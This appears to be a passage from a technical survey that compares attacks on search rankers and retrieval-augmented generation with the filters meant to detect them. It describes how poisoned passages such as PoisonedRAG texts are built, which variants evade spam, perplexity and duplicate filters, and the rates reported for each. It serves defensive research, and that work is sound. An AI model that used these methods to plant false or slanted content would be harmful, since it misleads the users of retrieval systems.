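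Even crude stuffing is easy to catch only when it adds many query words. At a threshold of 0.08, the filter detected 81% of documents with 50 added query words in the PRADA test and 68% in the RELEVANT test. The rate fell to about 40% for 25 words and 25% for five. The studies differ in other ways, but the trend fits the formula. Adding five query words was enough to lift a document by 32.6 places on average. Human judges suspected 95% of those documents, but the filter missed three quarters of them at this threshold.

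Small gaps in the table mean little. The RL-MARA and AttChain studies attacked the same ranker under nearly the same conditions, and both included the attack with 25 query words. Yet at a threshold of 0.04, the filter flagged 76.3% of the stuffed documents in one study and 64.0% in the other.

None of the three studies reports how often the filter flagged clean documents, even though all three scored the originals for grammar and showed them to human judges. The detection rates for AttChain, RL-MARA and the five-word version of RELEVANT are almost identical at every threshold, as one would expect if none of them changed the spam score and the filter was flagging documents that already scored high. But RELEVANT's synonyms had lower rates than its five added words on the same documents. Either the synonyms lowered the scores or the added words raised them, and we can't tell which without the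 rate for clean documents.

### Query words in fluent sentences, and perplexity

IDEM, an earlier attack that both 2024 studies used for comparison, inserts a sentence linking the document to the query. For a page about headaches and the query "treating tension headaches medication", it wrote a grammatical sentence that mentioned tension, headaches and medications. In the AttChain study, the filter flagged 16.8% of IDEM's documents at a threshold of 0.08 and 71.8% at 0.02. These rates were higher than PRADA's, though judges found IDEM's text much more natural. Liu and colleagues attributed the difference to the query words in IDEM's sentences. Those words raise the spam score whether or not the sentence reads well.

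In the RL-MARA study, the average perplexity was 113.4 for PRADA's documents and 44.2 for the originals, so a perplexity filter might catch many of the synonym swaps that a spam score misses. The share of PRADA's documents that human judges accepted as unattacked fell from 62% in the RELEVANT study to 53% in the RL-MARA study and 48% in the AttChain study, against about 90% of the originals each time. The 85% in the first paper may therefore be too favourable, although the conditions were different and the later studies were trying to outperform PRADA.

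Perplexity is not much help against AttChain, whose altered documents had an average perplexity of 38.3, below the originals' 43.8. The two distributions overlapped heavily, so Liu and colleagues concluded that a perplexity filter would either remove too many originals or miss many attacks. They also found that each altered document stayed so close in meaning to its original that a search engine would have trouble spotting the attack as an unusual edit. They suggest looking for signs of machine-written text, but that would also flag honest publishers who write with language models.

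### What natural wording costs the attacker

RELEVANT and RL-MARA both reward natural wording as well as a higher rank, so the researchers could turn off the reward for natural wording and measure the difference. The table below shows the results for RELEVANT on MS MARCO. The first column counts only documents that rose in rank for every query in their group.

| Version of RELEVANT | Rose for every query | Average places gained | Flagged at 0.08 | Judged unattacked |
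|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 words added, natural | 48.6% | 36.7 | 6.4% | 82% |
| 5 words added, unrestricted | 55.8% | 39.2 | 9.7% | 14% |
| Synonyms, natural | 40.1% | 27.8 | 4.5% | 75% |
| Synonyms, unrestricted | 45.1% | 33.7 | 9.0% | 34% |

Natural wording lowered the attacker's documents by 2.5 places in the ranking with added words and by 5.9 places with synonyms. It gave little protection from the spam filter at a threshold of 0.08, which caught fewer than one in ten of the unrestricted documents anyway, so an attacker who expected only that filter would have had little reason to write naturally. Natural wording helped most against human readers, but it also helped against the filter at 0.02, where it cut the detection rate from 54.5% to 38.3% for added words and from 46.0% to 25.6% for synonyms.

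RL-MARA shows a similar pattern. Removing its reward for natural wording raised the share of its documents that the filter flagged at a threshold of 0.08 from 6.2% to 15.8%, and lowered the share that judges accepted from 87% to 58%. Its ranking gains grew as Liu and colleagues reduced the weight on naturalness, but then levelled off, so removing the last of that weight would have improved rankings by almost nothing.

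The trade-off does not always hold across different methods. In a test against RankLLM that targeted the five lowest-ranked documents for each MS MARCO query, AttChain raised documents by 84.3 places on average and got 31.6% of them into the top ten. Replacing 25 words with query words looked less natural and was also less effective, with an average gain of 63.9 places and 19.7% of documents reaching the top ten. A spam filter can make crude repetition unattractive, but these results suggest that it would not push a capable attacker towards a weaker method.

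Bigdeli, Khosrojerdi and colleagues argue in *Led to Mislead* that AttChain's repeated edits can drift away from the message the attacker wanted to promote. That would matter a great deal in RAG poisoning, where the document has to keep its false claim. They also report that they could not reproduce RL-MARA, because its code is not public and its description lacks the necessary detail, so its figures still rely on the original team's own results.

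Liu and colleagues also tried a defence based on changes in rank rather than on how a text reads. They retrained the ranker in four rounds, each time treating documents that had jumped more than 20 places as bad examples. The average gain from five added query words fell from 32.6 places to 7.2, and RELEVANT's gain from five words fell from 36.7 to 17.4. RELEVANT may have kept more of its gain because it adapted after every round, while the query words stayed the same. The defence works only if the ranker's owner can compare a document's position before and after an edit, so it doesn't work against a newly planted document.

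### Inserted sentences and single words

Later attacks either use whole sentences written to fit the page or change a single word. Bigdeli, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2024) took the first approach in *EMPRA*, and report moving almost 96% of their target passages from positions 51–100 into the top ten. *Led to Mislead* describes CRAFT, a language model trained on examples of successful attack sentences. Its developers report that it raises rank more than earlier attacks did, and that spam filters largely fail to detect its texts.

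At the other extreme, *One Word is Enough* (Karmakar, Saha and colleagues, 2026) changed each passage by one word that sums up the query. It used MS MARCO passages and two standard sets of 43 and 54 queries, and compared its results with PRADA's. The table shows the results for the 43-query set with a BERT ranker. The strongest one-word version and PRADA both had full access to the ranker's internal calculations, which an outsider would not have. The version that puts the word at the start of the passage doesn't need that access.

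| Attack | Passages that rose | Average places gained | Words changed | Similarity to the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRADA | 96.7% | 17.8 | 12.3% | 0.87 |
| One word, best position | 91.0% | 13.0 | 1.5% | 0.97 |
| One word, at the start | 56.6% | 8.2 | 1.0% | 0.96 |

Against monoT5, a different ranker, the strongest one-word attack raised the rank of 65% of the passages, and PRADA raised 70%. Passages between about the 40th and 80th positions were the easiest to move. A gain of 13 places from there would not usually put a passage among the few that a RAG system gives its language model. Karmakar and colleagues point out that such a gain can still matter in systems with several ranking stages, since each stage drops the passages below a cut-off.

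They did not run a spam detector on the altered passages, but judging by the formula, it would probably have found very little. A word that is new to the text adds the same amount to the actual total and to the maximum, unless it is the rarest word there. In the invented document above, adding one word ten times rarer than the ordinary keywords would raise the score from 0.048 to 0.050.

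## A benchmark of detectors: fixed scores against trained classifiers

The attack studies ran the spamicity score on altered texts but not on the originals. Chen, He and colleagues scored both in *Defense of Adversarial Ranking Attack in Text Retrieval* (2023). On the same texts, they compared spamicity with perplexity, a grammar model and classifiers trained on examples of attacks. They also ran the detectors on short passages like those in a RAG system, rather than longer documents.

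### The passages and the detectors

The benchmark draws on the 8.8 million passages of MS MARCO. Chen and colleagues attacked MiniLM, a small neural ranker, which re-ordered the top 1,000 BM25 results for each query. For each query and attack, they altered a random passage ranked below 50th. They kept the original and the altered version as a pair only if the alteration raised the passage's rank. This left 143,897 pairs for training, 10,079 for validation and 10,065 for testing.

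PRADA's synonym swaps, IDEM's linking sentences and a third attack, PAT, each supplied about a third of the pairs. PAT, from 2022, adds a few words to the start of the passage, chosen to raise its rank while keeping the text fairly fluent.

The spamicity detector used the utility-based score from 2008, as implemented in software released with PAT. The perplexity detector used GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. Another detector scored linguistic acceptability, which is how well formed a sentence is. "The plumber fixed the sink" should score close to 1, and "The plumber sink the fixed" close to 0. This detector used RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, trained on sentences that people had marked as acceptable or not, without any examples of attacks.

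For each of these scores, the team tried many thresholds and kept the one that classified the training pairs most accurately, so even the untrained detectors relied on labelled attacks.

The trained classifiers were versions of BERT and RoBERTa that learned from the training pairs to tell altered passages from originals. One version of each model received only the passage, and the other also received the query.

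### Judging one passage at a time

In the first task, a detector had to decide whether a single passage was original or altered. Half of the test passages were altered, so a detector that flagged nothing would be right 50% of the time. The table shows the percentage of correct decisions when the team used all three attacks to choose thresholds and train classifiers.

| Detector | PRADA | PAT | IDEM | All |
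|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spamicity, threshold 0.16 | 48.9 | 58.3 | 69.8 | 59.2 |
| Perplexity, threshold 44 | 74.5 | 59.7 | 50.8 | 61.4 |
| Acceptability, threshold 0.67 | 80.9 | 80.3 | 58.7 | 73.1 |
| BERT, passage only | 93.1 | 97.6 | 94.2 | 95.0 |
| BERT, passage and query | 94.7 | 99.0 | 97.8 | 97.2 |
| RoBERTa, passage only | 99.0 | 99.2 | 96.1 | 98.0 |
| RoBERTa, passage and query | 99.6 | 99.7 | 98.8 | 99.4 |

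Spamicity performed worst overall, and on PRADA it did slightly worse than chance. It flagged 25.8% of PRADA's passages and 28.1% of their originals, so swapping in synonyms made a passage slightly less likely to be flagged. This supports the suspicion that most of the PRADA documents flagged in earlier tests had high scores before the attack.

Spamicity beat the other two fixed scores on only one attack, IDEM, which adds query words. It caught 68.9% of IDEM's altered passages but also flagged 29.3% of the originals. A threshold of 0.36 lowered the false-positive rate to under 1%, but it also lowered the detection rate to 3.9% for IDEM and 0.8% for PRADA.

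Perplexity had the opposite strengths, with detection rates of 76.4% for PRADA and 27.6% for IDEM. A filter that removed every passage that either score flagged would catch more of both, but it would also remove between 29% and 55% of clean passages, depending on how much the two sets of false positives overlap.

The attack studies used spamicity thresholds of 0.08 or lower on longer documents. In the benchmark, a threshold of 0.14 flagged 39% of clean passages, so 0.08 would flag at least as many. The benchmark's shorter texts probably explain part of this false-positive rate, and the way the software measures rarity may also contribute.

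### Attacks missing from the training data

The trained classifiers' near-perfect results depend on having examples of every attack. Chen and colleagues also trained classifiers on one attack at a time and tested them on all three. The next table shows the percentage of altered passages that the passage-only versions detected.

| Trained on | Classifier | PRADA | PAT | IDEM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
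| PRADA | BERT | 92.0 | 10.8 | 6.1 |
| PRADA | RoBERTa | 99.8 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| PAT | BERT | 3.1 | 99.6 | 4.1 |
| PAT | RoBERTa | 11.6 | 99.9 | 0.2 |
| IDEM | BERT | 8.5 | 26.6 | 95.7 |
| IDEM | RoBERTa | 2.2 | 11.7 | 96.1 |

After training on PRADA, RoBERTa detected almost all of PRADA's passages but none of IDEM's 3,472. The classifiers seem to have learned the traces of a particular method, such as an odd synonym or a few stray words at the start, rather than features common to manipulated text. The best result on a method not used in training came from a BERT classifier that also received the query. After training on IDEM, it detected 46.1% of PAT's passages.

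Acceptability did much better. With a threshold chosen on PRADA alone, it classified 80.5% of the PAT test passages and 73.0% of all test passages correctly, compared with 66% to 70% for the classifiers trained on PRADA. This is the benchmark's best evidence for a score that needs no training, but the score comes from a grammar model rather than a spam detector. Spamicity classified only 50.7% of all test passages correctly with a threshold chosen on PRADA, and 59.2% with one chosen on PAT or IDEM.

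The detectors also make different kinds of errors, which accuracy does not show. RoBERTa trained on PRADA missed nearly all passages from other attacks, but it wrongly flagged at most 0.3% of clean passages. The acceptability score wrongly flagged over 20% of them. Where poisoned documents are rare, a classifier gives almost no protection against an unfamiliar attack but removes few clean documents, while a fixed score with a threshold set to catch most attacks removes a large part of the collection.

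### Cleaning a ranked list

The second task measures that damage. Each test query came with up to 1,000 BM25 results, of which at most three were altered. The detector removed whatever it flagged, and MiniLM ranked the rest. Chen and colleagues measured the quality of the final list with MRR@10. Each query scores 1 divided by the position of the first relevant passage, or 0 if the top ten has none, and MRR@10 is the average of these scores.

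MRR@10 was 0.3919 without an attack and 0.3599 with the altered passages. The table shows the results after filtering. The classifiers were trained on all three attacks and flagged a passage only at a probability of 0.99 or higher.

| Detector | MRR@10 | Clean passages flagged | Relevant passages lost per query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spamicity, threshold 0.16 | 0.1215 | 30.3% | 0.74 |
| Perplexity, threshold 44 | 0.2734 | 26.2% | 0.31 |
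| Acceptability, threshold 0.67 | 0.3040 | 26.4% | 0.26 |
| BERT, passage only | 0.3856 | 2.2% | 0.02 |
| BERT, passage and query | 0.3345 | 1.0% | 0.15 |
| RoBERTa, passage only | 0.3852 | 1.2% | 0.02 |
| RoBERTa, passage and query | 0.3561 | 0.5% | 0.10 |

All three fixed scores did more harm than the attacks. When the team instead chose thresholds for the best MRR@10, each score flagged almost nothing and left the list as the attacks had made it. For spamicity, that threshold was 0.66. Hardly any passage scored higher, which is odd because the 2008 formula gives a score of 1 to any text that repeats no keyword. The software may treat such texts differently.

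Spamicity removed relevant passages more often than other clean passages. It removed only 30% of clean passages overall, but it lost 0.74 relevant passages per query, which is most of them, since MS MARCO queries usually have only one passage labelled as relevant. The higher loss may occur because a good answer tends to stay on one subject and repeat its name. If so, a RAG system with this filter would often lose the passage that answers the question.

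The passage-only classifiers recovered about 80% of the lost ranking quality. Some of that gain came from wrongly removing clean passages, which raises MRR when those passages rank above the relevant one. With BERT at its default threshold of 0.5, more than half of the removed passages that had ranked above the relevant one were clean.

Giving a classifier the query improved its accuracy on single passages but made the final list worse. Chen and colleagues explain that attacked passages look relevant to the query, so the classifier partly learns to detect relevance and then discards passages that really are relevant. The training data probably made this worse, because the original passages all ranked below 50th and few can have matched their queries well.

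### A trained filter for half a billion web pages

Trained spam filters have done much better on the open web. In *Efficient and Effective Spam Filtering and Re-ranking for Large Web Datasets*, Cormack, Smucker and Clarke (2010) scored all 503.9 million English pages of ClueWeb09, a collection downloaded from the web in early 2009. The scoring took about 48 hours on an ordinary PC.

Their filter split the first 35,000 bytes of each page, including its code, into all overlapping runs of four characters and recorded only which runs were present. It did not use word counts or links. Logistic regression, a simple statistical method, gave each run a weight according to whether it was more common in spam or in normal pages. A page's score was the sum of the weights of the runs it contained.

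Cormack and colleagues trained three versions of the filter on different examples:

- 767 spam and 7,474 normal pages from the UK collection that had served for the 2008 spamicity test,
- the top ten results for 1,000 popular searches, all labelled as spam without anyone checking, and 10,000 pages from the Open Directory Project, all labelled as normal, and
- 756 ClueWeb09 pages that the researchers had labelled in under two and a half hours.

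They tested the filters on pages that other people had labelled for different queries. They measured AUC, the probability that a random spam page gets a higher spam score than a random normal page. Guessing would give 0.5. On the full English collection, the filter trained on the old UK pages reached 0.94, the one trained on unchecked search results reached 0.88, and the one trained on hand-labelled pages reached 0.92. Averaging the three scores gave 0.95.

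A classifier trained on older pages from one country worked on the wider web, but classifiers in the 2023 benchmark failed when the attack changed. A likely reason is that spam pages in ClueWeb09 differed from normal pages in their whole vocabulary and layout, whereas a PRADA passage differs from its original in a few words. Cormack and colleagues also defined spam broadly enough to include low-quality pages unlikely to help with any search.

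The combined filter greatly improved search quality. The researchers applied it to 37 sets of search results that teams had submitted to TREC 2009, a research competition, for the full English collection. On average, an estimated 25% of the top ten results were relevant before filtering, and 42% were relevant after the filter removed the 70% of pages with the worst spam scores. One simple search method had the lowest score before filtering, at 8%, and rose to 44%, which was higher than any unfiltered result.

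Such heavy filtering helped because the unfiltered results were full of spam, which made up 81% of the pages in one sample of top-ten results. The filter did not help a set of results that came entirely from Wikipedia, where the share of relevant pages fell from 35% to 34%. A company's internal files or a curated encyclopedia are probably closer to the Wikipedia case, because they contain few bad documents and many good ones that a filter could wrongly remove.

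### Detection work from 2025 and 2026

Newer experiments confirm that trained classifiers are sensitive to their training data. In *Illusions of Relevance*, Tamber and Lin (2025) inserted queries or keywords into unrelated passages, and unrelated sentences into relevant ones. They trained two classifiers that differed only in the sentences inserted into their training passages: random MS MARCO sentences for one and potentially hateful machine-written sentences for the other. Although both were trained the same way on inserted queries, the classifier trained on hateful sentences missed 11.6% of passages with inserted queries on SciFact, a set of scientific texts, while the other missed 0.3%.

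False-positive rates were mostly below 2%, but they also varied by collection. The classifier trained on hateful sentences wrongly flagged 12.6% of the passages in FiQA, a collection of financial texts with many informal posts. Tamber and Lin suspect that coarse language caused these errors.

Even training a classifier on the right kind of attack may not help it detect false statements in RAG documents. In *RAGuard*, Kumar, Nielson and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite correct passages to add invented facts, contradictions or bad reasoning, and trained BERT to tell the rewritten passages from the originals. On questions from Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches, BERT was about 59% accurate. It detected 23% of the poisoned passages, and its precision implies that it flagged about 4% of the clean ones. The dataset had only 300 poisoned passages, so a larger one might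 give better results, but the rewritten passages stayed close to the originals in wording and style, which leaves a text classifier little to learn from.

Fixed scores have also become less effective. In tests by Bigdeli and colleagues, texts from their CRAFT attack passed an acceptability check more often than those from competing attacks, and a spam score flagged them about as rarely as it flagged the original texts. *Beyond Explicit Refusals* (2026) reports a similar problem for perplexity. On Natural Questions, clean passages had an average perplexity of 29.0 and varied widely, while passages from the DEJA attack averaged 12.2. On FiQA, a standard perplexity filter missed every attack. Flagging unusually low perplexity instead would have removed the most reliable clean passages.

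In *Towards Unsupervised Adversarial Document Detection in Retrieval Augmented Generation Systems*, Levi (2026) tries to detect poisoned documents without using labelled attacks. A language model summarises five retrieved passages, and the detector checks whether the model's uncertainty, its internal activity or the meaning of the summary differs markedly from what clean passages produce. The method detected 80.5% of the sets that included poison from Zou and colleagues' attack. Levi did not measure false positives, and the comparison requires passages already known to be clean.

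A simple rule can still work well against one specific type of attack. *CamoDocs* (2026) tests a filter that removes a retrieved passage if part of it closely matches the user's question. The filter needs no training and easily flags Zou and colleagues' poisoned texts, which include the question. It has little effect on answers when there is no attack, because clean passages rarely contain text so close to a full question.

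## PoisonedRAG: copying the question into the passage

Each poisoned text in Zou and colleagues' attack, PoisonedRAG, has two parts, because it must both be retrieved and mislead the language model. The part that gets the text retrieved normally comes first. The part that misleads the model is a false statement of about 30 words, which GPT-4 wrote for the experiments.

In the black-box version, the attacker can neither inspect nor query the retriever, and the passage opens with the target question, word for word. In the white-box version, the attacker knows the retriever's parameters and uses them to tune the opening words to the question. The tuned opening often reads as a string of disconnected words, but the false statement after it stays readable.

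### Why the copied question works

Suppose somebody asks, "Which year did the Elmford footbridge open?" Elmford is an invented town, and its bridge opened in 1958. The corpus contains these two passages:

- Clean: "The Elmford footbridge opened in 1958 after two years of construction and replaced a ferry that had crossed the river since 1870."
- Poisoned: "Which year did the Elmford footbridge open? The Elmford footbridge opened in 1962, when a brass band led the first walkers across the river."

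The rare words "Elmford" and "footbridge" each appear twice in the poisoned passage and once in the clean one, so a word-matching retriever will probably rank the poisoned passage higher.

Dense retrieval has a similar weakness. Suppose embeddings have only two numbers and the question's embedding is (1, 0). The clean passage, at (0.8, 0.6), has a cosine of 0.80 with the question. The false statement about the brass band, at (0.6, 0.8), would score 0.60 by itself. If the encoder gave the copied question and the false statement equal weight, the whole poisoned passage would be at their average, (0.8, 0.4). Its cosine would be 0.89, so it would rank above the clean passage. Real encoders combine the parts of a text in more complicated ways, but the copied question still moves the passage's embedding closer to the question's.

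### Success rates

Zou and colleagues tested the attack on 100 questions from each of three sets: Natural Questions (NQ), HotpotQA and MS MARCO. The corpora held about 2.7 million, 5.2 million and 8.8 million clean texts, respectively. The researchers used GPT-4 to generate a wrong answer for each question, then planted five poisoned texts to support that answer. The retriever returned five passages per question, and in the main test PaLM 2, a Google language model, generated the answers.

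The table shows the attack success rate for the black-box version and for texts with the copied question moved or removed. The figures in brackets are the average share of the five planted texts that the retriever returned.

| Planted text | NQ | HotpotQA | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question, then false statement | 97% (96%) | 99% (100%) | 91% (89%) |
| False statement, then question | 96% (95%) | 96% (100%) | 94% (86%) |
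| False statement only | 69% (48%) | 100% (99%) | 57% (36%) |
| Question only | 3% (100%) | 6% (100%) | 2% (100%) |

The standard black-box text had success rates of 88% to 99% across eight language models. The white-box version did about as well, so knowing the retriever gave the attacker little advantage. On a corpus of 21 million Wikipedia passages, the attack had success rates of 94% to 100%.

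Putting the question at the end of the passage made little difference, so an attacker could easily avoid a filter that checked only the opening sentence. Removing the question reduced the success rate considerably on NQ and MS MARCO but not at all on HotpotQA. On HotpotQA, an attacker could therefore evade even a perfect filter for copied questions by leaving the question out, with no loss of success. Because HotpotQA questions combine facts from several articles, a false statement written to answer the whole question may match it better than any real article.

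Zou and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the false answer appeared anywhere in the response. This included a response from GPT-4 that gave the false answer for "an alternate universe" and then the correct one for the real world. When people checked the NQ responses, the attack's success rate fell from 97% to 92% against GPT-4 and rose from 97% to 98% against PaLM 2, so the automatic count was roughly right.

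The number of planted texts matters more. With five planted and five retrieved, the passages given to the language model were often all poisoned. When only one of the five retrieved passages was poisoned, the attack success rate on NQ was 48%. In *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) planted one PoisonedRAG text per question. The retriever returned it for 99% of the NQ questions, but the attack succeeded on only 52% to 69% of them, depending on the language model. They consider five texts per question unrealistic, because most of the 50 NQ questions they examined had fewer than three relevant passages among the top five.

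An operator would probably not notice the planted texts by chance. Zou and colleagues asked 1,000 other NQ questions, and the black-box texts were retrieved for 0.3% of them and changed none of the answers.

### The defences in the original paper

Zou and colleagues tried four defences: removing duplicates, filtering by perplexity, rewording the question and retrieving more passages. They did not compute spamicity scores, but FlippedRAG later did for PoisonedRAG texts.

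To remove duplicates, PoisonedRAG computed a SHA-256 hash of every text in the corpus and filtered out texts with matching hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a text's exact characters, and changing even one character gives a different hash. The attack's success rates stayed exactly the same, at 97% on NQ, 99% on HotpotQA and 91% on MS MARCO, because the five poisoned texts for each question contained the same question but different false statements.

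A looser comparison of whole texts might not help much either. Suppose two poisoned texts have 40 distinct words each and share only the ten words of the question. Together they contain 70 distinct words, so the overlap is 10 ÷ 70, or 14%, far too low for a filter that detects near-copies. Hashing each sentence separately would reveal the repeated question. But legitimate pages also repeat questions, for example in lists of frequently asked questions, and an attacker who planted only one text per question would leave no repetition to detect.

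The perplexity filter also did poorly. Zou and colleagues plotted its ROC curve, which shows the detection rate against the false-positive rate at every threshold. Thresholds that caught most of the poisoned texts also flagged a large share of the clean ones. The area under the curve (AUC) was slightly higher for the white-box texts than for the black-box ones. This makes sense because a white-box text usually has a garbled opening, while a black-box text consists of an ordinary question and a fluent statement by GPT-4.

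Averaging over the whole text can hide a garbled opening. For example, a text with ten garbled words, each with a probability of 1 in 1,000, followed by 30 normal words, each with a probability of 1 in 20, has a perplexity of about 53. That would not stand out in Chen and colleagues' benchmark, where a threshold of 44 flagged 26% of clean passages. Scoring the first ten words separately would give a perplexity of 1,000, which might expose the white-box texts but would not detect a copied question in normal English.

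Zou and colleagues say they calculated perplexity with OpenAI's cl100k_base, but this is a tokenizer, which splits text into pieces and does not assign probabilities. A language model must have supplied the probabilities, and the paper does not name one, so the curves are hard to compare with perplexity results from other studies.

For the rewording defence, GPT-4 wrote five new versions of each question, and the system searched with those instead. This is meant to reduce the word overlap between the query and the poisoned passage (*DenialRAG*, 2026). The attack's success rate fell from 97% to 87% on NQ, from 99% to 93% on HotpotQA and from 91% to 79% on MS MARCO. In Zhang and colleagues' test with one planted text, it fell only from 69% to 65% on NQ. A reworded question keeps its meaning, so a dense retriever still scores it as similar to the original question copied into the passage.

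Retrieving more passages reduces the poisoned share of the context. With 50 passages instead of five, at most 10% of the context came from the attacker, but the black-box attack still succeeded on 41% of HotpotQA questions. The language model also has to process ten times as many passages for every answer, and an attacker can respond by planting more texts.

### Checking passages for the question

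None of these defences checks directly for the question in the passage. An ingestion filter has no query to compare a document with. It could flag any document that contains a question followed by an answer, but that would include quizzes, interviews, forum threads and help pages. A more selective filter could compare new documents with a log of users' past questions, but it would need a large log and would miss questions that nobody had asked yet.

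At retrieval, the system can check passages for a copy of the user's query, but an exact match would miss planted texts when the user phrases the question differently from the attacker. After GPT-4 reworded the NQ questions, the retriever still returned 83% of the planted texts, which contained the original wording rather than the new one. The check must therefore also flag close matches, which raises the risk of removing clean passages.

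The filter's performance depends heavily on how it measures closeness. The keywords in the Elmford query are "year", "Elmford", "footbridge" and "open". These words, including other forms such as "opened", make up 7 of the 24 words in the poisoned passage (29%) and 4 of the 22 in the clean one (18%). A threshold of 25% would separate the two, but it would also remove the accurate sentence "The Elmford footbridge opened in 1958", where three of the six words are keywords.

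The longest run of words shared with the query is a better test in this case. The poisoned passage shares all seven words in order, while each clean text shares only three, "the Elmford footbridge". But if the user asked "When did the footbridge in Elmford open?", the poisoned passage's longest run would shrink to two words, "did the". The filter could then compare the query with each sentence by meaning, as the *CamoDocs* filter does with parts of a passage. It could still wrongly flag help pages that print a common question above its answer, and these pages are often the best source.

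FilterRAG, which *InceptionRAG* describes as measuring how densely a passage uses query-related words, also looks for words from the answer. According to *Defending Against Knowledge Poisoning Attacks During Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), a small language model first writes an answer from the query and one retrieved passage. The filter then looks in the passage for words related to either the query or that answer, because the query alone would not reveal how the passage affects the answer. This gives the filter evidence about the false statement as well as the copied question. But a clean passage that answers the question also contains such words, and the system must run the extra model on every retrieved passage.

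Comparing passages with the current query also assumes that the attacker copied that query. Shao, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *POISONCRAFT*, adapted PoisonedRAG for an attacker who doesn't know what users will ask. They copied questions from a fifth of each test set into the planted texts, changed the goal to recommending a harmful website, and tested the attack on the other questions. Their planted texts equalled 0.5% of the corpus, far more than Zou and colleagues planted.

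With Zou and colleagues' default retriever, at least one planted text reached the top five for 5.5% of the NQ questions and 82.7% of the HotpotQA questions. Shao and colleagues attribute the difference to HotpotQA's questions being more alike. Comparing passages with the current query might miss many of the HotpotQA texts, because they contain a different question. Comparing them with a log of past questions would work better if the log included the copied questions.

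### Chunking and re-ranking

Nie, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Poison Fails After Retrieval*, tested whether PoisonedRAG survives re-ranking and chunking (splitting documents into shorter pieces before indexing). They also tested their own attack, CRCP, which writes passages so that each chunk makes sense and supports the false answer on its own. The table gives the attack success rates when GPT-4o writes the answers.

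| Attack and pipeline | NQ | HotpotQA | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, retriever only | 88.2% | 87.6% | 85.3% |
| PoisonedRAG, chunking and re-ranking | 13.3% | 16.7% | 15.3% |
| CRCP, retriever only | 92.8% | 92.6% | 90.1% |
| CRCP, chunking and re-ranking | 92.2% | 91.8% | 89.2% |

The result was similar for five other language models, with PoisonedRAG succeeding on 12% to 17% of questions in the full pipeline. Nie and colleagues give two reasons. Chunking can separate the words that match the question from the false answer, and re-rankers place passages that answer the question directly above those that merely have a similar embedding.

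To measure the effect of chunking, they divided the similarity between the question and a document's best chunk by the similarity between the question and the whole document. A value near 1 means that splitting the document barely weakens the attack. With chunks of 128 characters, the median was 0.32 for PoisonedRAG and 0.81 for CRCP. They estimate that a chunk needs a value of about 0.70 to get through re-ranking reliably, and all 100 PoisonedRAG documents in the test fell below that.

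These figures are hard to reconcile with the original attack. A PoisonedRAG text has about 40 words, or roughly 250 characters, so chunks of 512 characters would normally leave it whole. Chunks of 128 characters would split it, but the first chunk would usually contain the entire question, and in Zou and colleagues' test the retriever always returned texts consisting of the question alone. Nie and colleagues may have used longer documents, in which case their results are weaker evidence about short planted passages.

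The re-ranking result is also surprising. A short text that repeats the question and then answers it should rank highly with a model that favours direct answers. In the earlier ranking studies, adding query words raised documents' positions even with neural re-rankers. Nie and colleagues' paper is also inconsistent. They write that removing the reward for coherent text lowered CRCP's success rate by 19 points, but their table shows a drop from 92.2% to 43.4%. Another team needs to confirm the fall in PoisonedRAG's success rate before anyone relies on re-ranking as a defence.

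Zou and colleagues tested a related safeguard, CRAG, which uses a small model to judge whether retrieved texts are relevant to the question. The black-box attack still succeeded on 74% to 78% of questions. The poisoned texts are relevant to the question, so a relevance check is unlikely to reject them.

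## FlippedRAG: spamicity scoring tried on poisoned RAG documents

*FlippedRAG* (2025), by a team at Wuhan University, presents an attack of the same name and tests a spamicity filter against that attack, PoisonedRAG and five others. Unlike most attack studies, the paper also gives the filter's results for clean documents.

### Controversial questions and seven attacks

The Wuhan team wanted to change the opinions in a system's answers rather than the facts. It took questions, such as whether schools should use corporal punishment, from ProCon.org, a website that collects arguments for and against disputed policies. The site covered more than 80 topics with about 30 passages each, and every passage took one side. The team chose 30 topics at random and combined the passages with others from MS MARCO to make a corpus of about 500,000 documents. The retriever returned three passages per question,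 and an open language model such as Llama-3 wrote the answer.

The corpus already contains passages that argue for the side the attacker wants, so the attacker only has to get them into the top three results and doesn't need to invent a false statement. FlippedRAG uses the PAT method from 2022 to add a short string of words to the start of each passage. A small ranking model, trained to imitate the system's retriever, guides the choice of words.

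The other six attacks produce different kinds of documents:

- PoisonedRAG texts, which the team adapted so that an extreme opinion follows the copied question
- PAT texts, made with a ranking model that has not learned to imitate the retriever
- "Disinformation", short background texts that a language model writes in support of the opinion
- prompt injection, in which the document contains an instruction to the language model
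- "static text", a fixed sentence that casts doubt on passages for the other side
- GARAG texts, which contain small changes such as typing errors.

### Detection rates beside the clean rate

The table shows the percentage of documents that the filter flagged at each threshold. The last two rows subtract the rate for clean documents.

| Documents | 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.15 | 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
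| FlippedRAG | 2.5 | 9.0 | 24.8 | 51.5 | 76.7 |
| PoisonedRAG | 67.5 | 88.8 | 98.0 | 99.2 | 100.0 |
| PAT | 1.5 | 6.6 | 19.0 | 40.9 | 68.6 |
| Disinformation | 1.3 | 4.7 | 11.6 | 27.9 | 57.4 |
| GARAG | 1.9 | 4.8 | 11.8 | 25.5 | 46.8 |
| Prompt injection | 1.6 | 5.2 | 10.0 | 22.2 | 44.7 |
| Static text | 1.0 | 3.3 | 9.7 | 23.2 | 44.4 |
| Clean | 0.3 | 2.0 | 7.2 | 21.7 | 41.6 |
| FlippedRAG minus clean | 2.2 | 7.0 | 17.6 | 29.8 | 35.1 |
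| PoisonedRAG minus clean | 67.2 | 86.8 | 90.8 | 77.5 | 58.4 |

The filter best separates PoisonedRAG texts from clean documents at a threshold of 0.2, where it flags 98.0% of the poisoned texts and 7.2% of the clean ones. Nearly all the additional texts it flags at lower thresholds are clean, because few poisoned texts remain unflagged.

For FlippedRAG, the gap grows as the threshold falls, reaching its maximum of 35.1 points at a threshold of 0.1, where the filter also removes 41.6% of clean documents.

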